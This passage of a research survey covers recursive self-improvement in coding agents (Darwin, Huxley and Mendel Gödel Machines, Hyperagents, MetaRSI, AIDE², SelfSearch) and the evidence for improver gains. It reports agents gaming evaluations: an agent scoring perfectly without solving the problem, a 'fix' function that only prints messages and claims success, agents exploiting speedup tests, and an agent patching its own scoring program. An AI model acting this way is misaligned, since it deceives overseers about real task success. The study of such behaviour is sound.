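When the first agent made every change, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full gain on each benchmark, so most of the improvement didn't require the improver to change. Self-modification added 11 percentage points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

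Later agents seem to have been better at editing an agent's code without breaking it, which may explain why letting them make the changes helped. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 26 when the first agent made every change.

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this does not show that an archive is better than undoing bad changes, because that version kept changes that lowered the score as long as the agent could still edit code. The variant that always modified the best agent is closer to SSA, because it returned to the earlier agent whenever a change failed to improve on it. It did much better than the version without an archive, but scored 10.3 points lower than the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot.

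It is hard to judge how reliable these differences are. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the other versions. All versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but on SWE-bench the version with a fixed improver and the one without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full DGM. The fixed-improver version might have narrowed the gap in a longer run, although its progress had already slowed.

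Later experiments with more repeats found smaller gains from editing scaffolds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran each of their search methods 12 times and tested the resulting agents on tasks not used in the search. They tested two language models on Polyglot and on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. Their best method raised the average score by 4 to 8 points. This was not a repeat of the DGM experiment, because the starting scaffold and search methods were different. But the results suggest that a rise of 30 points on tasks used in the search is a poor guide to what scaffold editing usually achieves.

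### What the agent can and cannot change

For a DGM agent, the scaffold is the policy. A lasting edit to the scaffold is a bias shift because, even before the agent sees the next task, the edit changes which solutions it is likely to try. For example, a tool that replaces specific text makes small corrections easy, whereas the original tool favoured rewriting whole files. The agent uses the same tools to edit its own code, so the edit also affects which self-modifications the agent is likely to produce.

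But much of the inductive bias lies outside the scaffold. The language model's weights determine which code it is likely to write, and the DGM never changes them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training program, but considered this too expensive for their experiments.

The agent also cannot change the benchmark, the rule for entering the archive or the formula for choosing parents. Lu similarly treats the agents' code and the archive as the parts of the DGM that change, and the language model and test results as outside resources.

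The diagnosis step is fixed too, so the DGM can improve how it carries out a suggestion but not how it arrives at one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out this limit in *Hyperagents*, which makes the step editable. The DGM therefore relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because self-modification is itself a coding task, but it would be much less reasonable for an agent tested on writing poetry.

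An agent cannot write itself a higher score, the way H59 did in EURISKO, because it cannot reach the benchmark or the archive. The score can still be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that faults in a benchmark can pass into a self-modifying agent's later versions and often persist there, although in the DGM this happened only after the researchers changed one of its prompts.

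### Coding agents since the experiment

The DGM's scores date from early 2025, and coding agents have since become far more capable. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent. In June, Anthropic reported 95.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5, according to van Weelie (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The benchmark has also lost much of its value. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after reviewing 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall details of some tasks or their official solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training.

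All four tasks that OpenAI gives as examples of such recall were among the 200 in the DGM experiment. OpenAI tested newer models, so it is unclear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen these tasks. Even if it had, that alone could not explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the first agent and the best agent used the same model.

OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty, and withdraws the recommendation.

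Current agents can take on much larger projects than the tasks in these benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they wrote a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop. The model, released in November 2026, scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a newer coding benchmark.

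Better language models account for much of this progress, and the DGM cannot change its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on existing coding benchmarks, but they expect tools, external memory and parallel work to remain essential for harder tasks. Darzi and colleagues report that a successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, scored 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, compared with the DGM's 30.7 per cent. The successor used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than o3-mini, so these scores don't show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

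## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a change by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a system of self-modifying coding agents that chooses which agent to modify next by how well each agent's descendants perform. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), it keeps an archive of agents, but the DGM chooses which to modify mainly by their own test scores. The DGM's method makes sense only if agents that score well also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be.

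### Clades and clade metaproductivity

A *clade* is an agent together with all its descendants. The term comes from biology, where mammals form a clade, and the system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley. The *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) of an agent a is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over the final clade of a

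Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation E is needed because nobody knows in advance which edits the agents will make.

HGM can't observe CMP, so it pools all the tests that members of the clade have taken so far and uses the share they passed as an estimate.

| | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
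| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

Agent A has the better score of its own, but HGM prefers to modify agent B.

CMP depends on the best member of a clade, whereas the estimate is an average over all the clade's tests. HGM reduces this difference by giving more tests to agents that do well. Suppose a clade has one agent that passes 80 per cent of its tests and another that passes 20 per cent. With 10 tests each, the estimate is 50 per cent. If the better agent takes 40 tests and the worse one takes 5, the estimate rises to 33 out of 45, or 73 per cent.

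The estimate does not help judge a newly created agent. Darzi and colleagues point out that HGM treats all untested agents alike, whatever their edits changed.

### Creating agents and testing them

HGM chooses parents by *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for dividing effort between options that look good and options that are still uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible pass rates, and it modifies the agent with the highest number. If the agent's clade has passed s tests and failed f, the distribution is Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)). With few tests the distribution is wide, so HGM sometimes picks an agent whose clade has a low average pass rate.

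If A and B were the only candidates and τ were 1, HGM would choose B about 94 per cent of the time. The same method applied to the agents' own scores would choose A about 80 per cent of the time. τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 2 halfway through the search and 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. As τ grows, the distributions narrow and HGM takes fewer chances on uncertain clades.

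The DGM tests every new agent straight away, using 60 tasks if the agent works. HGM runs one test at a time and decides after each whether to run another or create a new agent. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests there are about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents. HGM again uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test, but with each agent's own results.

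But a short record can make a new agent look better than it is, because HGM runs many tests in parallel and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then do much worse. This bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but most agents never take that many. So HGM makes its final choice using a cautious estimate of each agent's own score, which favours an agent that passed 32 of 35 tests over one that passed 4 of 4.

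### Theorem 1: the link to the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine accepts a change only after proving that it is worthwhile. According to Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues, a system that knew the exact CMP of every agent could do the same job without proofs, under these assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent counts, and the system earns no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result does not depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
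- The Gödel machine knows the utility function, and its proofs use up none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the Gödel machine holds two agents at a time, a parent and its newest child. It keeps one to modify next and drops the other, and at the end it returns one of the last two. Every agent it can still return therefore belongs to the clade of the one it kept. The expected final score after keeping an agent is that agent's CMP, as long as the machine also makes the best choices later. If the parent has a CMP of 0.55 and the child 0.60, the machine should accept the child, even if the child currently scores lower.

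The theorem is correct but establishes little about HGM itself. The Gödel machine's proofs would have to compare exact CMP values, so a system that already knew those values wouldn't need to search for proofs. The assumptions also remove two of the main difficulties of the original Gödel machine, having only a single life and the time spent finding proofs. HGM can only estimate CMP from existing descendants, and the theorem doesn't bound the loss that an error in that estimate can cause.

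### How well a clade's record predicts its best agent

To compare the two kinds of record, Wang and colleagues analyzed finished searches by HGM, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that always modifies the agent with the best score so far. For each agent, they found the highest score among its descendants and checked how well the system's measure predicted it. The measure was the agent's own score for the DGM and SICA, and the clade estimate for HGM. They calculated the clade estimate without the agent's own tests or the whole branch containing the best descendant.

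| Correlation with the best descendant's score | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 SWE-bench tasks, weighted by number of tests | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| 60 SWE-bench tasks, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted by number of tests | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

The clade estimate did best in every row, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. Each system also grew its own tree, so the three measures were tested on different agents. The clade estimate also included tests that HGM ran long after it had to choose a parent. The correlations show that different branches of a clade tend to do similarly well, but they are weaker evidence that HGM could have predicted early on which clades would succeed.

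*Beneath the Surface* (2026) offers a separate test. It compared four groups of four parent agents, and each parent produced three modified versions, its children. The highest-scoring parent in each group was never the one whose children improved most on their parent. This result adds only a little support, because it would happen by chance about a third of the time and because a high-scoring parent leaves its children less room to improve.

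### Scores on 60 tasks

Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents' code and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two Qwen models took these roles.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
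| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 tasks on SWE-bench, two more than the DGM. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, on which HGM also solved two more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, particularly as the table gives only one result per system. SICA's SWE-bench score is not a fair comparison because its run broke down after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the language model.

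The saving in computer time is much larger. HGM used less than half as many CPU-hours as the DGM on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot. However, this may be due more to HGM's parallel scheduling than to its choice of parents, since both systems ran the same number of tests. The experiment changed the choice of parents, the testing schedule and the choice of the final agent at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

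Darzi and colleagues included a simplified HGM in their repeated runs. On tasks not used in the search, it improved on the starting agent by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. It also beat a method that chose parents by their own scores in all four combinations of language model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But the other method used at least two thirds of its tests on preparation and then created only 24 new agents, while HGM created 144 or 176. The gap may therefore come from HGM trying more agents.

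### A longer run and transfer to new tasks

The strongest result for HGM comes from a run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 8,000 tests. The starting agent had only a command line and solved 53.2 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5 mini. The best agent HGM found solved 41 more tasks, for a score of 61.4 per cent. At the time, this was the highest score on the benchmark's public leaderboard among agents using GPT-5 mini.

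Because the search had used these tasks, Wang and colleagues also ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, where 207 of the 300 tasks were new to it. They compared it with SWE-agent, the leading human-designed agent on the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Agent and language model | 207 new tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
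| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

The gain over the starting agent was 5.3 points on the new tasks and 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search, so most of the improvement carried over.

Wang and colleagues describe HGM's agent as matching human design. With GPT-5 mini, it performed about as well as SWE-agent, solving 83 of the new tasks against 82. The comparison in the last two rows is weaker evidence about the scaffolds because the language models differ. The results there also differ by only one task, and in the 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues, HGM's agent was one task behind. Even so, HGM started from a very simple agent and reached the level of a human-designed scaffold.

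### Crediting a change with what followed

HGM and the success-story algorithm (SSA), both of which Jürgen Schmidhuber helped to develop, judge a change by what happens after it. SSA has to do this within a single life, whereas HGM can reset its tests and try several continuations of the same agent. If one edit turns out badly, the agent's other children may still show that the agent was worth building on. Like the DGM, HGM keeps weak agents instead of undoing changes, but it spends less effort on weak clades.

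Both methods can give credit to a useless change if better ones follow it. Wang and colleagues print part of an edit in which one of their agents adds a function for resolving errors. The function only writes messages, such as one that it would try to install a missing module, and then reports that it has attempted a fix. If a later edit improved the agent's descendants, the pass rate of the whole clade would rise and this edit would share the credit. HGM could check such an edit by running the agent with and without it on the same tasks, but its estimate only pools the clade's results.

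### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing failures before editing

HGM improves the choice of parent but still bases each edit on one failed task. In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's way of choosing agents and gave the improver more to work with. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) uses three kinds of evidence:

- **One failure.** The agent studies one failed attempt, as in HGM.
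- **Two tasks.** The agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a common weakness.
- **Two lineages.** MGM compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the tree. If one succeeded, the agent that failed adapts the successful approach to its own code.

When all three are available, MGM uses each kind of comparison 45 per cent of the time and a single failure 10 per cent of the time. The comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the attempts.

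A simple model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose each task depends on five of an agent's 100 components. After one failure, any of those five could be the cause. If two failures have the same cause, the two tasks share that component and, on average, only 0.16 others, so the agent has few components left to check. The argument depends on the failures having a common cause, which the agent can't know in advance.

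Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each search had 200 tests and created 24 agents. They also ran MGM on Polyglot without each kind of comparison.

| Search method | Polyglot | SWE-bench, 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| HGM | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| MGM | 93.2% | 78.3% |
| MGM without comparing two tasks | 79.7% | |
| MGM without comparing two lineages | 74.6% | |

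MGM leads HGM by only three tasks on SWE-bench but by much more on Polyglot. MGM's agent did equally well on the full Polyglot benchmark, solving 210 of 225 tasks. Its scaffold also transferred better to 60 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, of which MGM's Polyglot agent solved 26.7 per cent, HGM's 13.3 per cent and the starting agent 16.7 per cent.

The results of removing one kind of comparison from MGM are harder to interpret. Without comparisons between lineages, MGM did slightly worse than HGM, although it had an extra source of evidence. Either comparing two tasks helps only when lineages are compared too, or the results vary a lot from run to run. Luck in choosing the final agent may also have affected the results, since HGM's choice on Polyglot was based on only 14 tests and MGM's on 35. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they were able to do only a few independent runs.

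Scores from studies with different language models are not comparable. With Qwen3.6, the starting agent solved 68.3 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, more than the 56.7 per cent that HGM's best agent had reached with GPT-5 mini. MGM's 78.3 per cent is 5 points higher than HGM's score with Qwen3.6, but 21.6 points higher than HGM's older score with GPT-5 mini.

A larger model specialised in coding did not help either. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the starting agent solved 33.3 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, HGM's agent 40.0 per cent and MGM's 41.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model is good at writing code but worse at working out why an agent failed, which it must do to make a useful edit. Qwen3.6 did much better on general reasoning tests, which fits this explanation, but two models are too few to confirm it.

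## Does the improver itself get better? Tests from 2026

A system can produce better and better agents without getting any better at improving them. Levin tree search, for example, learned to solve thousands of puzzles with a training method that never changed. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a fixed procedure can also keep producing better versions of a robot's controller. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the improver gets better too.

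### Why rising scores cannot settle the question

Suppose a system starts with an agent that solves 20 per cent of its tasks. The original improver modifies this agent and raises its score by 10 points. A new improver then modifies the resulting agent and raises its score by another 20 points. The new improver may be twice as good as the old one, or the second agent may have been easier to improve, for example because it had just acquired a tool that made further changes simple.

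| Improver and starting agent | Did the run try it? | Gain if the new improver is better | Gain if the second agent is easier to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old improver, first agent | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| New improver, second agent | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Old improver, second agent | No | 10 | 20 |
| New improver, first agent | No | 20 | 10 |

Both explanations predict the same scores for the combinations tested in the run. Repeating the run would not show which explanation is right, because it would again pair the old improver with the first agent and the new improver with the second.

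Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on agent s with a given budget. A run measures g only for the pairs of agent and improver that occur in it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if the agent's state always determines its improver, no number of such runs can show whether the improver makes any difference to the gain.

The remedy is a *same-start comparison*. The researchers give the old and new improvers each a copy of the same agent and the same budget, then test the resulting agents on tasks not used in the search. The new improver is better for that starting agent if g(s, new) is greater than g(s, old). Using two starting agents with equal scores is not enough, because one may be easier to improve than the other.

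Many studies instead compare whole runs in which the improver changes with runs in which it stays fixed. The 1997 experiments with incremental self-improvement lacked this comparison. It shows whether letting the improver change helps over a run, but it doesn't show that the last improver is better than the first, because the two runs soon work on different agents. A series of different improvers might also do well just because they try a wider variety of changes.

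### STOP: an improver that works on its own code

An early same-start comparison comes from STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to its own source code.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from each round on the same tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved version helped when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

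Model strength still matters in newer systems. *Position* (2026) compared models of different sizes as improvers. The smaller ones more often misjudged why an agent had failed and proposed fragile changes that did not pass verification.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) by making the whole improver editable, including the step that decides what to change. A *hyperagent* is a single Python program that contains a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which is the improver and can modify any part of the program, including its own code.

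Both parts start out simple. The task agent sends each task to a language model once and returns the answer. The meta agent is told where to find the code and earlier test results and how many iterations remain, and may then make any changes. The system keeps an archive, as the DGM does. The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

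Zhang and colleagues first ran the system on Polyglot, the coding benchmark they had used for the DGM. The median score over five runs rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain was similar to the DGM's, although the new system was not designed specifically for coding.

The next experiment combined two other kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, the agent writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. The robot had to walk forward during the search but raise its body as high as possible in the final test, so the agent had to write a new reward function. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations each.

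| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First improver makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system, which has an editable improver, did significantly better on both tasks than the version with a fixed improver. It also did better than the DGM that researchers had adapted by hand to each task, but that difference was not statistically significant.

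The gains in paper review look larger than they are because the first agent scored 0.0 for giving answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5, so fixing the format could account for most of the rise to 0.710.

### Moving an improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvers from these runs would also work on a task the runs had not included, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts.

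The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and froze its improver, so that it could change the task agent but not itself. Each improver then had 50 iterations to produce a better grader. To find out which part of the hyperagent mattered, they also transferred the improver and the task agent separately.

| Improver | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
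|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This experiment tests all four combinations of improver and task agent, including the two that an ordinary run leaves out. Starting from the original task agent, the transferred improver gained 0.620 and the original improver gained nothing. The transferred task agent made little difference.

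Chen and colleagues did not count the transfer experiment as a same-start comparison, because it moved the improver and the task agent together. The 3 November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* addresses this objection by separating them. Both improvers had the same number of iterations, but they may not have used the same amount of computation.

The result is good evidence that the improver got better, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The original task agent again scored 0.0 because of its answer format, so much of the difference may come from whether an improver fixed the format within 50 iterations.

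The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer runs. When the improver could keep changing for 200 iterations, the system reached a median score of 0.610 starting from the original hyperagent and 0.640 starting from the transferred ones, and this difference could easily be chance. The earlier experience clearly saved time, but it may not have led to a better grader.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general methods that the improvers had developed, especially keeping records. One hyperagent wrote code to log every version's score and calculate whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. It also stored notes for later iterations. In one note, it recorded that version 55 was its most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was less accurate but better balanced, and that it should try to combine the two. In the success-story algorithm,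 the designers supply the record and the rule for using it. The hyperagent added a record of its own, although it did not control the archive or the test scores.

### One starting system, two improvers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, ran a same-start comparison with their system, MetaRSI. MetaRSI can improve a language model by generating training data from the model's own attempts, editing its scaffold or adjusting its weights. The improver decides which of these to do next and how to turn a failure into a proposed change. After each round, a higher-level component revises how the improver makes these decisions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B plays every role, so the gains do not come from a stronger teacher model.

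In the first round, the original improver raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. The researchers then copied the resulting system and had the original improver work on one copy and the revised improver on the other, each with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver was ahead on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. These figures are averages over five runs.

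Tan and colleagues continued both paths to a total of five rounds. The gain per round fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points with the original improver and from 7.2 to 1.4 points with the repeatedly revised one. Gains can therefore shrink even with a better improver, because each round leaves less to improve.

The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions and 20.7 without. Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding, but compounding would require the improver's advantage to grow from round to round. To show that, they would have to repeat the same-start comparison in later rounds, because the two improvers were working on different systems from the third round on.

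*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second same-start comparison, which had no clear winner. Its system, AIDE², improves agents that do machine-learning research. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or finding a better algorithm for a scheduling-type problem. It sees a public score for each solution and has a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent, the improver, rewrites the inner agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises a hidden score, calculated from data the inner agent never sees.

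Over an eight-day run, the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-designed research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. That agent was also the outer agent throughout the run, so the improver never changed and the rise is evidence only that the product got better.

To test the improver, Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first 50 steps and used it as the outer agent. They compared it with the human-designed agent in three runs of 50 steps each. Both improved the same inner agent. The average final score was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one.

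The runs with the discovered agent approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. But the results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. The discovered agent was not obviously worse at improving agents than the one that produced it.

### Learning from records of self-modification

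If keeping records made the hyperagents better improvers, taking records away should make an improver worse. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested this with an agent that rewrites its own code without seeing benchmark results. Each version instead receives records of earlier editing sessions, which contain the agent's reasoning, tool calls, failed actions and changes. The edited version then becomes the next improver. SelfSearch doesn't accept or reject changes based on performance, so a change stays unless a later version removes it.

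Yang and colleagues ran two lineages for ten generations, and each lineage could read the other's records. They repeated the search without the records, and again with the first agent making every change. The table shows the average score of the two final agents on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |
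| No past records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| First agent makes every change | 74.6% | 83.8% |

Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models. Withholding past records lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9 points, respectively. Each average covers 240 attempts, so the drops amount to four to seven solved tasks and could be due to chance. The tests also compare whole runs, so they don't show how a later improver would have done from the same starting point as the first.

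The tools the agents wrote are more informative about what changed. In the sixth generation, one lineage using the GPT models built a reader for long records of editing sessions. In the next generation, it used the reader to study a search tool in the other lineage's record and copied that tool into its own code. The final agents never used the reader on a benchmark task, so its direct effect was on how the agent modified itself. The search tool was also useful for ordinary coding tasks.

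The DGM relies on better coding to improve self-modification, and SelfSearch suggests that practice at self-modification can also improve coding. With the DeepSeek models, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose 5 points after this practice, and the whole search cost $4.03.

### Gains from luck and extra computation

Even the claim that a system has produced a better agent needs care if the system tried many changes and kept the highest-scoring one. Chen and colleagues calculate what would happen if a system tested equally good agents one after another and their scores differed only by chance. The second agent would have a 1/2 probability of setting a new record, the third 1/3, and so on. After 99 proposed changes, the system would have accepted 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 of them on average. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the score would have risen by about 2.5 standard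 deviations.

AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites in its main run, two in one further run and four in another. These numbers alone are weak evidence of progress. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely when every agent attempts the same tasks, so it gives only a rough standard of comparison.

A hidden score does not remove this problem, because AIDE² used that score to choose between rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the search. The agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four. One benchmark involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task the search had not included.

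The researchers also measured how often agents exploited a test. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the gains survived when the code was part of a real training program. The first agent exploited the test in 55 per cent of cases, the final agent in 32 per cent, and the human-designed agent in 39 per cent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the human-designed one differed by three cases.

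Part of the rise in the hidden score may come from a change in how the work was scored. The scoring program for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch made the score more accurate, but it also meant the agent could affect how its work was scored, as the heuristics in EURISKO could.

Searching for better scaffolds also uses computation that could go to more attempts at the original tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes agents for finding and exploiting security flaws that revise their scaffolds after failed attempts. They solved more problems than the original agent did in 16 attempts at each. The paper concludes that the new scaffolds made the agents more capable, rather than just giving them more chances to succeed by luck. This result supports using computation to improve scaffolds only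 if the search used no more of it than the 16 attempts did.

### How many studies ran the right comparison

Researchers use the term *recursive self-improvement* for systems whose improvements help them make further improvements. Chen and colleagues examined how well the evidence in this field supports its claims. They searched titles and abstracts up to 17 October 2026 for this phrase or a close variant. They found 90 studies that tested such a system and described it as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed that the improver had become better.

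| Comparison of improvers | Studies |
|---|---|
| Old and new improver, same start and same budget | 4 |
| Old and new improver, same start, equal budgets not stated | 3 |
| Whole runs with a changing and a fixed improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method did better than the alternative in 22 of the 23 studies that made some comparison. But only four, including STOP and MetaRSI, ran a same-start comparison with equal budgets. STOP had mixed results, and the other three favoured the later improver.

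Only 20 of the 90 studies both repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results outside the search. Just 33 compared their system with an alternative on the same budget, so for most of the others it is unclear whether self-improvement was a better use of computation than a simpler method.

The audit measures what studies reported, so a missing comparison does not mean an improver failed to get better. Its search also missed similar work that does not use the phrase. Among 20 well-known studies that Chen and colleagues examined separately, eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP included a comparison from the same starting point with equal budgets.

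Some of the counts depend on judgement. A language model helped classify the papers initially. A person independently classified a sample, and a third reader settled 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Chen and colleagues therefore relied on a separate, independent classification for the comparisons of improvers. The two classifications agreed on the type of comparison in 81 per cent of cases. The figure of four is less certain than it looks, but even if all seven same-start comparisons had used equal budgets, they would cover only about a quarter of the claims.

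The evidence is weaker still for robots. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots improved their behaviour or their learning procedures, but none that isolated a gain from the improver improving itself. Trials on real robots take time and cause wear, so it is much harder to start two improvers from identical conditions.

### When a whole company speeds up

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. This can speed up progress even if no single program becomes a better improver. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a series helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Progress can also accelerate because more people and agents work in parallel, or because they can reuse more of others' work.

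Suppose one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of computation, and the next takes 20 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of computation. If human work is the bottleneck and computers are plentiful, the second improvement could arrive five times as fast, although it needs ten times as much computation. Whether this is a gain by Sunehag's criterion depends on how one counts human work and computation.

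A company's people, models, computers and accumulated code all change at the same time, so a faster pace of development does not show how much better the models themselves have become at making improvements. A same-start comparison would have to give an older and a newer model the same staff, computers and code, and measure what each team produced.

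## Theorems on when a changed bias still allows learning

An experiment can show that a change of bias helped on the tasks tested. Learning theorists study the more general question of when a learner that has changed its bias will still do well on tasks and examples it has not seen. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) showed that learners can do so when they meet many related tasks.

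### Learning a bias from many tasks

Baxter uses handwriting as an example. Recognising an A is one task, recognising a B is another, and a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with all such tasks. The learner aims to find this kind of shared bias from examples.

Baxter assumes that tasks come from a probability distribution, called the *environment*. The designer supplies a family of possible biases, each a set of models. The learner draws n tasks from the environment and m examples of each task. It then chooses the set that has the lowest average error on these examples when its best model is used for each task. For later tasks, the learner searches only that set.

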